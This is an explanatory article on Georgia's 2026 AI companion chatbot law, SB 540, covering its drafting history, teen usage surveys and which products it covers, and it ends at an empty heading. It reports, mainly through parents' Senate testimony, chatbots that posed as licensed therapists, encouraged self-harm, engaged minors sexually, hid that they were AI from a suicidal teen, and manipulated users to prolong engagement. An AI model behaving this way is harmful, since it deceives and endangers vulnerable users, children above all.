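# Georgia's 2026 law on AI companion chatbots (Senate Bill 540)

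## What is an AI companion chatbot, and what did Georgia enact?

Georgia Senate Bill 540 (SB 540) is a 2026 state law on AI companion chatbots, which are programs that talk with a person as a friend, partner or confidant would and keep the relationship going from day to day. Companies that offer these programs in Georgia will have to remind users that they are talking to software, maintain a procedure for users in crisis, and limit what the chatbot generates for users under 18. Governor Brian Kemp signed the bill in May 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

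### How a companion chatbot works

Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI are typical companion apps. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. A language model on its own has no fixed character and no memory of earlier conversations, so the app's developers add both.

A chatbot's character comes from a persona, a written description (name, temperament, backstory, manner of speech) that the software puts before the conversation each time it runs the model, so that it replies in that voice. Users can often write the persona themselves or pick a figure from a game or television series. Memory comes from storage outside the model. The app saves earlier messages, or short notes on them, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, so a chatbot can ask on Thursday about the exam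 a user mentioned on Monday. A model generates text only when a program runs it, and an app can do this while nobody is typing, for instance on a timer, then send the result to the user's phone as a message. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reporting on the bill in March 2026, identified memory and unprompted emotional questions as the advanced features of these products. Legislators based the legal definition on much the same features.

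A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on the same kind of model as a companion app. Its makers sell it for many tasks, and people talk to it to get an answer or a piece of work, whereas a companion app sells the conversation itself. This difference is more about purpose and marketing than engineering, and it has been shrinking. ChatGPT can also remember details about a user between sessions, and it will take on a persona if asked. Some people drift from one use to the other without changing apps. O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, reported how the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine described that drift in their son's use of ChatGPT.

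### How many teenagers use them

Jason Anavitarte, the Republican majority leader of the Georgia Senate, sponsored the bill. The Senate's press release, *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026), contains one statistic, which it attributes to unnamed "recent studies": "72% of teenagers have used AI companions, with nearly half reporting regular use." The number comes from a single survey that Robb and Mann (2025) reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns on children's use of technology.

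NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for that survey between April 30 and May 14, 2025. Of these, 719 came from a panel that NORC recruits by randomly sampling households, and 341 came from a commercial panel that isn't randomly sampled. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points. The question was "How often do you interact with AI companions?" The 72% includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never", from teenagers who had tried a companion once to those who talk to one every night. Robb and Mann counted 52% of all the teenagers as regular users, meaning a few times a month or more (the press release's "nearly half" is slightly low), and 13% as daily users.

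The survey's definition of a companion matters more than any of this. Before the question, respondents read a description of companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." The definition gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. That distinction is hard for a 13-year-old to make, and Robb and Mann list as a limitation that some respondents may have counted ordinary ChatGPT use, which would inflate the total. Robb repeated this doubt to Education Week (2025) but said "it's likely still a lot of kids using" companions.

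Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported the figure for teenagers who "have used AI companions" as the share using AI "for companionship", a much stronger claim that does not match how most respondents described their use. When Robb and Mann asked how respondents used or viewed AI companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program". A third chose at least one social use: 18% practised conversation, 12% sought emotional or mental health support, 12% role-played, 9% saw the chatbot as a friend or best friend, and 8% had romantic or flirtatious exchanges (respondents could choose several).

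A second survey, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), asked about chatbots in general and then about particular uses. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. The most common uses were searching for information (57%) and schoolwork (54%). Only 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

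Two surveys with very different headlines give the same figure, 12%, for nearly the same behaviour. If the concern is teenagers who rely on a chatbot for emotional support, that figure is a far better starting point than 72%. Twelve percent of American teenagers is more than two million people.

The newest large survey suggests a higher figure, though its question was broader. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds (67%) had used AI chatbots. Of those who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or just under a third of the whole sample. A quarter of those who had done so said they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people do. These results and the 72% don't show a trend, because the 2026 questionnaire's definition of AI named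 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several others but no companion app, and the sample included children as young as nine. It is also unclear how much of the gap between Pew's 12% and this third comes from growth over half a year and how much from the wording, since "discussing feelings" covers more than "emotional support or advice".

Among children who used AI, 45% of those who often or sometimes felt lonely had talked to it about feelings or personal problems, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Common Sense Media says that unhappy children may go looking for support and that heavy use may displace healthier ways of coping. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

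Adults do this much less, or are less willing to report it. In February 2026, 10% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

### The death of a 14-year-old, and a Senate hearing

Cases like that of Sewell Setzer III probably moved legislators more than surveys did. Setzer, of Orlando, Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024 (Insurance Journal, *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing*, 2025). He had spent his last months in close conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, and had formed what researchers at Common Sense Media and Stanford called "an intense emotional bond" with one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution retold the case in the week the bill was waiting to go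 to the governor.

His mother, Megan Garcia, is a lawyer and has sued the company. On September 16, 2025, she testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley of Missouri. According to the committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia described chatbots that played romantic partners in sexual role-play and others that posed as psychotherapists and falsely claimed a licence. She said that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was an AI and that he should get help from a human, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. SB 540 has provisions on nearly everything she described, but its crisis rules do not expressly require alerting an adult.

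Two other parents testified. A mother from East Texas, appearing as Jane Doe, said that Character.AI chatbots had exposed her son to sexual exploitation and encouraged him to harm himself. He was in residential treatment under constant monitoring at the time. Matthew Raine spoke about his son Adam, who had died after long use of ChatGPT. The remaining witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Hawley had invited company representatives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but none testified, so the senators heard no company response to the parents' sworn allegations.

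Georgia Senate Republicans cited the hearing in their release as a reason for the law, recalling "a few mothers" whose children had died by suicide after using "the AI companion tool". This is not quite accurate, because one mother and one father had each lost a child, and the father's son had used a general-purpose assistant. The difference matters because the hardest question about the law's scope is whether rules for companion apps also cover ChatGPT. The hearing is also a likely way the 72% figure reached Georgia legislators, since Torney (2025) included it in written testimony for the hearing and the release mentions the survey and the hearing in consecutive sentences.

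### The law in outline

SB 540 applies to operators of AI companion chatbots available to users in Georgia. An operator must tell every user that they are talking to a chatbot, not a person, at the start of each session and at least every three hours after that (every hour for minors). It may offer the chatbot only if it has a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicide, self-harm and similar danger, and it must publish a summary of that protocol and a yearly count of the crisis referrals it makes. It may not program the chatbot to pose as a licensed therapist or doctor. For minors, the operator must take reasonable measures against sexual content, simulated romance, encouragement to keep secrets from parents or withdraw from other people, and specified techniques for prolonging use, such as acting hurt when the child tries to leave. It must also offer account controls to minors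 or their parents, and check users' ages before opening any feature that can generate sexually explicit material. The duties begin on July 1, 2027. The state Attorney General enforces them in court, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per knowing violation.

Governor Kemp signed the bill on May 11, 2026, and it became Act 518, according to the timeline in PRIA's *Georgia SB 540*, a legislative tracker. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), another tracker, lists the bill as passed on the same day. Anavitarte's May 15 release announces that Kemp "has signed" the bill but doesn't say when, so May 15 is the date of the announcement. The May 11 date also fits Kemp's deadline to sign or veto the bill, which was May 12 according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026). If he had done neither, the bill would have become law anyway.

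The law has no official name beyond its number, which is the better term to search for. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* adds section 39-5-6 to the state code without giving it a short title. Some trackers, including Ungovr, call the law the "Conversational AI Safety Act", but that phrase does not appear in the bill as passed. The name may well be based on the bill's official caption, which still refers to "conversational AI services", a term the final text mostly dropped.

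Under the law, an *operator* is a person or company that "owns, controls, or develops and makes available" a companion chatbot to users in Georgia. A *minor* is anyone under 18, so a 17-year-old gets the same protections as a nine-year-old.

Most of the rules on what a chatbot may generate with minors require operators to take *reasonable measures*, meaning sensible precautions rather than a guaranteed result. Language models are too unpredictable for any filter to catch everything, so a single failure of a well-tested filter does not necessarily break the law. An operator with no filter has almost certainly broken it. Many cases fall between these two, and the Georgia General Assembly left the phrase undefined but allowed the Attorney General to issue guidance on it. The requirement to give periodic reminders does not have this flexibility, so an operator that omits the disclosure violates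 it.

A statute creates a *private right of action* when it gives an injured person the right to sue over a breach of that statute. SB 540 does not create one, as a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026), reports. Riggall (2026), in *Ga. Law Expands Safeguards For Chatbot Users*, described Georgia as "shutting the door on private litigation" over violations, which is stronger than the law's wording supports. Declining to create a new kind of lawsuit is different from forbidding existing kinds, and a clause in SB 540 preserves "any other remedy available at law or equity".

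*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress could pass a valid statute on companion chatbots that overrides some or all of Georgia's requirements. Georgia Republicans considered this possibility when they set the law's start date. President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous and excessive" AI laws, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that legislators were wary of provoking the White House. State Representative Todd Jones told the paper that the delay gave Washington "about a year and three months to get it right."

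## How did the bill change before it passed?

SB 540 went through five versions between February 20 and March 25, 2026. It began as a close copy of bills that Google was supporting in other states. Senators who had spent months studying children's use of technology then made it much stricter, and two House committees rewrote it to focus on companion chatbots.

### The study committee of 2025

In 2025 the Georgia Senate created a committee to study how social media and AI affect children. Sally Harrell, an Atlanta Democrat, and Jason Anavitarte sponsored the measure, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Resolution 431* (2025). Harrell and Shawn Still, a Republican, co-chaired the committee. PAGE's *Senate Committee Examining Keeping Kids Safe Online Meets* (2025), a report from a Georgia educators' association, lists the other members as Republicans Marty Harbin and Ed Setzler and Democrat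 Sheikh Rahman.

After five months of testimony, the committee unanimously adopted its final report on December 10. The Georgia Senate's *Senate Study Committee on the Impact of Social Media and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the recommendations, two of which concern chatbots. The committee wanted Georgia to define AI platforms as products, so that people could sue over injuries from them under product liability law, as they can with defective goods. It also wanted safeguards for chatbots that minors use, including safety testing, transparency and limits on emotionally manipulative behaviour. Senator Still expected opposition, saying that "the giant technology companies don't want this."

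Anavitarte filed SB 540 on February 19, with Still and Harbin among the sponsors. It was separate from the two bills that committee members filed a few days later, which the Georgia Senate's *Georgia Senators File Bipartisan Bills to Protect Kids Online* (2026) describes as the result of their recommendations. Harrell's SB 495 dealt with addictive design and data collection, and Setzler's SB 488 would have made generative AI a product under Georgia law. SB 540 addressed the committee's concerns about transparency and emotional manipulation, but no version required safety testing.

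### The first text and where it came from

The version that the Georgia General Assembly received in February covered any "conversational AI service" and did not mention companions. It defined the term as a generative AI program open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". On its face, that included ChatGPT and the Gemini app as well as Character.AI. One of the bill's six exemptions was for chatbots that are features of another kind of software, which could have excluded Meta AI inside Instagram or Gemini inside Gmail.

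Operators had to give regular reminders only to minors, either by keeping a disclaimer permanently on the screen or by showing a notice at the start of each session and every three hours. Adults were entitled to a disclosure only if they could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person. Operators also had to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual content or simulating romance or emotional dependence with minors, and to make reasonable efforts to refer users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to crisis services. The Attorney General could seek $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, a maximum that would have been negligible for the largest technology companies.

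Most of this wording had already appeared in other states' bills. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), which State Senator Eliot Bostar introduced on January 21, has almost the same definition and the same six exemptions. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) does too, but adds one more exemption. All three bills offer a choice between a permanent disclaimer and notices every three hours, and all three prohibit giving minors points "at unpredictable intervals" to increase engagement. They list the same four examples of how a chatbot might pass for human, in the same order, and use the same figures of $1,000 and $500,000. Idaho and Nebraska both called their bills a conversational AI safety act, which is another possible source of the name some trackers use for Georgia's law.

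The differences are small, but most of them make Georgia's text stricter. The Idaho and Nebraska bills counted a user as a minor only if the operator had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age, a condition that Georgia's text lacked. Both bills also stated that they created no private right of action, and Idaho's also barred anyone from using it to support a private lawsuit under any other law. Georgia's text did not mention private lawsuits. But the Idaho and Nebraska bills let the state recover actual damages, and Georgia's first text did not.

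Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a news report from March 2026, also identified similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii and Arizona, and found that Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the drafting of the common model. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Transformer that technology lobbyists "supply full bill text and amendments". Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, had not seen a model bill but said that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators.

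Legislative records from the other states support the idea that Google was closely involved. At the hearing recorded in the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), a senator holding a letter from the trade group TechNet asked Bostar, "did they bring you the bill?" Bostar said that it had started with his own interest in the subject, and that he had then worked "with the industry" on the statutory solutions. Google's representative was the first witness in support, and nobody testified against the bill. The Idaho Legislature's *Minutes Senate State Affairs Committee* (2026) lists a Google representative as the only witness on S 1297. Sievers (2026) reported in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* that a Google manager told Arizona legislators the company already had every safeguard in Arizona's version of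 the bill.

By September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) had reported that Google was drafting such laws and that technology companies wanted rules that would exempt some of their key products. Google, or someone working with it, probably supplied much of the shared text. It is less clear how the text reached Anavitarte. Georgia's drafts do not mention Google, and the case for a connection there rests on the wording. The model also passed in other states. WashU Law's *Safety*, a list of state AI laws, includes Idaho's S 1297 and a Nebraska act with the same title as Bostar's bill, which passed as part of LB 525.

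### The Senate committee removes the cap

The Senate Committee on Children and Families heard the bill on February 24. Citizen Portal's *Senate committee amends and advances bill to curb AI chatbot harms* (2026) describes some of the discussion, but it is an AI-generated summary of the meeting video and less reliable than the drafts. Supporters included Mike Griffin of the Georgia Baptist Mission Board and Polly McKinney of Voices for Georgia's Children, an advocacy group. A senator named Jackson asked how an operator would tell a minor from an adult, and Anavitarte conceded that the bill did not prescribe a method. Brooke Mills, another witness, urged caution about how age checks would work, and others pointed out that companies had exposed people's identity data after introducing such checks.

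Some members doubted that enforcement by the Attorney General alone would be enough. One of them, unnamed in the summary, proposed removing the $500,000 limit, and the committee agreed. Without the limit, an operator's liability could grow with the number of violations.

The committee reported the bill the next day as a substitute, a full replacement text. Besides removing the cap, the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to SB 540* (2026) made two less noticed changes. It gave account tools only to parents, whereas the first text had also given them to minors. It also changed the definition of an operator from a person that "owns, controls, or develops and makes available" a service to one that "owns, controls, and makes available" it. This made a company that developed a chatbot but left others to run it less likely to count as an operator. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement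 LB1185* (2026) and the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) show that legislators there also deleted "develops" from the same definition. The three bills therefore shared this edit as well as a starting text, although Georgia's House later put the word back.

### Two amendments on the Senate floor

The Senate took up the bill on March 6, tabled it, and brought it back the same day. It then adopted two amendments that made the bill much less like its model.

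Setzler, Bo Hatchett, Anavitarte and Harrell moved the first floor amendment. The Georgia General Assembly's *Floor Amend 1* (2026) adds one sentence, under which nothing in the bill would "limit or preclude any other available remedy at law or equity". Setzler was also trying to pass SB 488, which would have made it easier to sue AI companies, so he had an interest in preserving people's existing ability to sue. Idaho's bill contained a nearly opposite provision.

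Harrell, Anavitarte and Hatchett moved the second, the Georgia General Assembly's *Floor Amend 2* (2026), which made three changes:

- It struck the exemption for chatbots inside other products. Transformer later noted that Georgia's was the only one of the six bills without this exemption. The original had contained it, and this amendment is the reason it was missing.
- It required age verification before an operator gave access to any service that "could provide" sexually explicit synthetic content. The examples were government identification and any commercially reasonable method that met Identity Assurance Level 2, a federal standard for proving who someone is. Almost any general-purpose chatbot could produce such content if its filters failed, so a cautious operator might have checked everyone's identity.
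- It raised the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $10,000 per violation.

The study committee's clearest influence on SB 540 came through the two adopted floor amendments. Harrell and Setzler, two of its five members, had not sponsored the bill, but each was the first-named mover of one amendment. Anavitarte, the bill's sponsor, put his name to both, so they were not hostile to him. LegiScan lists a third amendment offered on the floor that day, but the version that the Georgia General Assembly labelled "as passed Senate" differs from the committee's text only by the two adopted changes. The vote was 54–0, according to PRIA.

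### The House turns it into a companion chatbot law

The House Committee on Technology and Infrastructure Innovation replaced almost all of the bill's text. Its substitute, the second *Substitute to SB 540* (Georgia General Assembly, 2026), was the first version of the bill to regulate "AI companion chatbots", defined as chatbots "capable of sustaining a relationship or simulated companionship across multiple interactions".

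That sounds much narrower than "conversational AI service", but may not have been. A definition based on capability depends on what a product can do, regardless of why its makers built it. ChatGPT, with its memory and personas, was arguably "capable" of companionship too. The committee also brought back an exemption for features inside other software, placing it at the end of an exemption for programming and business tools, where it was easy to miss.

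The new text placed much stricter requirements on the products it did cover. Operators now had to give reminders to every user, hourly for minors, and could no longer use a permanent disclaimer instead. They also had to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to users of any age. The short duty to refer people to crisis services became a detailed protocol, with methods for detecting danger and escalation procedures for repeated or severe warning signs. This version also added the reporting duties.

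The committee added the rules on secrecy, isolation and feigned distress to the protections for minors, and ended the list with a catch-all for "any other output reasonably likely to foster inappropriate emotional dependency". The catch-all would have covered harms not listed, but operators would have had to decide when a teenager's attachment becomes inappropriate. A separate provision flatly prohibited operators from knowingly using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, such as prompting them to come back for companionship.

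The committee also wanted an operator to notify a parent promptly, for instance by text message, if the parent's account was linked to a minor's and the operator determined that the minor was at material risk of severe harm. The operator could withhold the notice if it had a reasonable basis to believe that notification was not in the child's best interest. Minors with linked accounts would know in advance that a parent might be notified. Megan Garcia had told the US Senate that Character.AI had no way to alert an adult about her son. This was the only provision in any version of SB 540 that expressly required an operator to alert an adult, and it would not have helped a teenager who had opened an account without a parent's involvement.

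The House softened the Senate's age-check requirements. Its version required checks for a "feature or mode" that may generate explicit material, rather than for a whole service. It also let operators estimate a user's age instead of asking for documents, and restricted what they could do with the data.

The penalty rules became more lenient in some ways and stricter in others. The maximum of $10,000 per violation now applied only to knowing violations, and the Attorney General could give an operator 30 days to correct some first-time violations. But each day counted as a separate violation for each affected user, and the state could also seek compensatory damages and legal costs. An operator that knowingly broke a rule for 1,000 users on each of 30 days could in theory face a penalty of $300 million (30,000 violations at $10,000 each), compared with at most $500,000 under the bill as introduced.

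### The final text

The House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, then offered another version, the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to SB 540*, which became law. It kept most of the structure of the technology committee's version, including the penalty rules, but changed who the bill covered and removed several of the strictest duties.

The committee redefined a companion chatbot as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Under this wording, a product that can act as a companion is not covered unless it was designed to. The committee also loosened the exemption for customer-service chatbots. Previously, such a chatbot was exempt only if it did not sustain a relationship and was not designed to elicit attachment,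 but now either condition was enough. For the second time, however, legislators removed the exemption for features inside other software.

A new exemption covered chatbots connected with video games, films, television and theme parks, if they stay on that subject and avoid topics such as mental health and self-harm. Idaho's Senate had adopted nearly the same wording, but only for video games. The House substitutes name only a committee, so they do not show which legislator or company wanted this or any other change.

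The Rules Committee deleted the catch-all provision on emotional dependency and the notices to parents. It limited the rule against chatbots posing as human to cases where the operator knows, or reasonably should have known, that the user is a minor. The outright ban on manipulative techniques became a duty to take reasonable measures against them. Minors regained access to their own account tools, which operators could now offer to "a minor or parent".

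The committee also set a start date of July 1, 2027, the same date as in the Idaho and Nebraska bills. Earlier versions had no start date, and a Georgia law without one normally takes effect on the July 1 after the governor signs it. The change therefore delayed the law by a year, which left Congress time to act first.

The House passed the bill 166–0 on March 25, the same day it received the committee report. Two days later, the Senate accepted the House text 44–1.

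| Version (2026) | Chatbots covered | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 20 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation, except those inside other products | Starting point | Starting point |
| Senate committee, February 25 | Same | $500,000 cap removed | Narrower definition of operator; account tools for parents only |
| Senate floor, March 6 | Chatbots inside other products added | $10,000 penalty; age verification; other legal remedies preserved | Nothing |
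| House technology committee, March | Chatbots capable of companionship; exemption for features inside other products restored | Reminders for all users; full crisis protocol; dependency ban; notices to parents; penalties per user and per day | Penalties for knowing violations only; lighter age checks; possible 30-day cure |
| House Rules Committee (final), March 25 | Chatbots designed for companionship; exemption for features removed again; entertainment exempt | Wider coverage of features inside other products | Dependency ban and notices dropped; human-posing rule for minors only; 2027 start |

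The final law covers fewer kinds of chatbot than the first text and requires much more of their operators. The House rewrite kept the Senate's two most important contributions, the removal of the cap and the clause on other remedies. Of the provisions that were dropped, the notice to parents probably matters most. A company can satisfy the final crisis rules by showing a child in danger a hotline number and following its own escalation procedures, without any family member finding out.

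### A request for a veto

On April 2 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, wrote to Governor Kemp asking him to veto the bill. In the letter, *SB 540* (2026), CCIA objected to the collection of personal data for age checks, to vague definitions and to the effect on free speech. It also complained that the bill mandated "parental access to all interactions", which no version had done, and asked whether customer-service chatbots would be covered, although the final text exempts many of them.

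CCIA had been much happier with Nebraska's LB 1185, which was nearly identical to Georgia's first text. In March comments opposing a broader Nebraska proposal, CCIA (2026) called LB 1185 a "light-touch, practical framework". The legislature sent SB 540 to Kemp on April 10, and he signed it a month later.

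## Which chatbots does the law cover?

SB 540 covers apps that sell companionship, such as Replika. It probably does not cover ChatGPT or Gemini in ordinary use, although the wording could be read either way. Whether it covers a chatbot inside a social network depends on what the company built the chatbot to do. A product is covered only if it meets a three-part definition and none of seven exemptions applies.

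### The definition

The Georgia General Assembly defined an AI companion chatbot as an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage further use;
- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
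- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins its three criteria with "and", so the law covers only products that meet all three. For example, it does not cover a journalling app that remembers every entry and discusses a user's marriage with her but never asks about her feelings unprompted.

The relationship can consist of "intimate, romantic, or platonic interactions or companionship", so a simulated best friend counts as much as a simulated girlfriend. Products other than phone apps can also qualify. A talking doll with a language model inside would be covered if its maker designed it to befriend a child in these three ways.

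Many close cases will probably depend on the second item, and the meaning of "unprompted" is unclear. It could cover only messages sent when the user has written nothing, or it could also cover an extra question inside a reply. For example, a chatbot might draft a resignation letter at a user's request, then add "How are you feeling about leaving?" The phrase "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt" fits the broader reading better, because it would add little if the rule covered only messages that respond to nothing. The broader reading would cover many more products, since chatbots often end a reply with a question. "Emotion based" is also undefined. If a user writes that her father has died and the chatbot asks how she is coping, the question is about emotion, but it is probably a direct response because she raised the subject.

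The word "designed" is also ambiguous. It could refer to what the maker intended or to what the finished product regularly does. The two meanings differ for a product that many people treat as a friend, even though the company never intended it to be used that way.

Georgia's definition matches New York's almost word for word. New York's appears in New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), part of a law in force since November 2025, and lawyers have read it in different ways. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes the law as covering systems "marketed as 'companions'". Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* contrasts such systems with "ordinary task-based chatbots". Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, an alert by the law firm Manatt, reads the law most broadly, including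 chatbots that merely "act as an AI companion". *The Chatbot Moment*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise classes New York's definition as based on a system's behaviour rather than its maker's intent.

Manatt probably reads Georgia's law too broadly. The House Rules Committee changed "capable of" to "designed to", which suggests that it wanted a narrower test than what a chatbot can do. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also treats Georgia's law as one of the narrower ones, limited to chatbots that sustain relationships.

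A company cannot avoid the law just by calling its companion chatbot an assistant. One exemption is for tools "designed and marketed" for certain kinds of work, but the definition says only "designed", so advertising is evidence of a chatbot's design and does not settle it. A court could also look at the persona instructions, the schedule of automatic messages and the company's internal goals. The law firm writing in the National Law Review advises companies to review what their chatbots generate and ask whether someone might see a sustained, emotion-based relationship in it. This advice is sensible under either reading, because a chatbot's regular behaviour is good evidence of what its maker wanted.

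The law lists several subjects on which the Attorney General may issue guidance. The list does not include the definition, but it is not exhaustive.

### The seven exemptions

| Exempt product | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Internal business system | The business uses it solely for internal purposes |
| Tool for software development, research, technical assistance or enterprise productivity | Its design and marketing are primarily for those uses |
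| Customer-service chatbot | It does not sustain a relationship across interactions, or its design does not aim at emotional attachment (either is enough) |
| Stand-alone smart speaker or voice assistant | Its design aims neither at a relationship across interactions nor at emotional attachment |
| Educational tool | It is narrowly tailored, its sole purpose is to support specific curriculum-aligned objectives, and it is not for open-ended companionship |
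| Video-game character or chatbot | It keeps to the game's subject and is not capable of open-ended companionship or of discussing self-harm, suicide or sexually explicit conduct |
| Chatbot connected with a video game, film, television programme or theme park | It replies only on that subject and does not discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors |

A product that fails one of these conditions loses the exemption, but the law covers it only if it also meets the definition. Several of the exemptions therefore change very little. For example, a smart speaker that wasn't designed to sustain a relationship would not meet the definition anyway, so its exemption mainly reassures the maker.

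The law does not exempt general-purpose assistants, wellness apps, therapy chatbots, small companies or free products. It bars operators from programming a chatbot to claim a professional licence unless the operator is authorised to provide the service, which implies that the law covers some licensed providers' chatbots.

### Companion and character apps

The law clearly covers Replika. Its developer advertises it on the App Store as "your AI companion for everyday life", with "sharper memory, proactive check-ins". The app usually remembers a user's favourite books and music and the friends and family they mention, according to the help page *Profile Information*. Another help page, *How do I set up my app's notifications*, describes messages that follow up on an earlier conversation or check "how you're feeling". The second kind of message asks an emotion-based question, and the app can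 send it without the user writing first.

Users must switch these notifications on, so the company could argue that users have solicited the questions. That argument seems weak, because permission to send messages is not a request for any particular question, and an app can ask the same questions during a conversation with notifications off.

Apps that offer many characters are harder to classify, because one character may be a boyfriend and another a historical figure who answers questions about Rome. The definition applies to a "system", but the text does not specify whether that means the whole app or each character. The safer choice for an operator is to treat the whole app as covered, since the same software provides the memory and messages for every character.

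The entertainment exemption would not usually cover such an app. Sewell Setzer's chatbot was modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and the exemption includes systems "related to" a television programme, whether or not the studio has approved them. But it applies only while the chatbot keeps to the programme and avoids subjects such as mental health and self-harm. A chatbot that talks with a teenager about his own life and his suicidal thoughts meets neither condition.

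### ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants

A general-purpose assistant with memory meets at least part of the definition. It can retain information between sessions, and some people talk to it about personal matters for months. It may also ask emotional questions unprompted, depending on the model, the settings and what counts as "unprompted". Whether its maker designed it to simulate a relationship is the most doubtful point.

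OpenAI's published rules for its models support the view that it did not set out to build a companion. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". That year OpenAI also added a section to the rules on avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance, according to a summary by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that OpenAI would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. A company that tests for emotional reliance in order to reduce it can argue fairly convincingly that it is not trying to build a companion.

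Even the memory feature may not match the first item exactly, since the stored information must serve both to personalise the conversation "and facilitate ongoing engagement". OpenAI revised its rules in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new passage in them on using memories to understand what people intend and prefer. OpenAI could say that this use of memory is meant to improve accuracy rather than engagement, though in practice the same memory serves both.

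There is evidence that some people become emotionally attached to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote that "we want ChatGPT to feel like yours", and warns that adapting tone and memory to each person can create false intimacy. It also reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a small share of a very large number of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who did not want to give up GPT-4o, an older, overly agreeable model.

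Users' attachment to a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the law covers it, because coverage depends on how the chatbot is designed. People also grow attached to cars and to characters in novels. The argument for coverage would be stronger if a company knew which features caused the attachment and kept or promoted them for that reason. Internal documents could prove this, and the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit.

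Users can also turn an assistant into a companion by asking it to play a partner and check in on their feelings. The questions are then hardly "unsolicited", because the user requested them, and the user has also supplied much of the design. If the company offered a "friend" mode with memory and emotional check-ins, that mode would probably meet the definition. It is less clear whether the law would then cover the rest of the assistant too, since the text again refers only to a "system".

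The law requires operators to offer tools to restrict "relationship-simulation features, if any" on minors' accounts. The state could cite "if any" to argue for broad coverage. Every product that meets the final definition simulates a relationship, so the phrase makes sense only if the law also covers chatbots that don't. But the phrase was more likely left in through careless editing. It first appeared in the House technology committee's version, which had the broader definition, and the Rules Committee did not remove it.

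SB 540 probably doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT. If a court decided that it did, no exemption would clearly apply. The exemption for productivity tools requires that a product be designed and marketed "primarily" for software development, research, technical assistance or enterprise productivity. A version sold to companies for office work might qualify, but the consumer app would have difficulty qualifying because people use it for recipes, schoolwork and much else.

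### Are Meta and Google "squarely in scope"?

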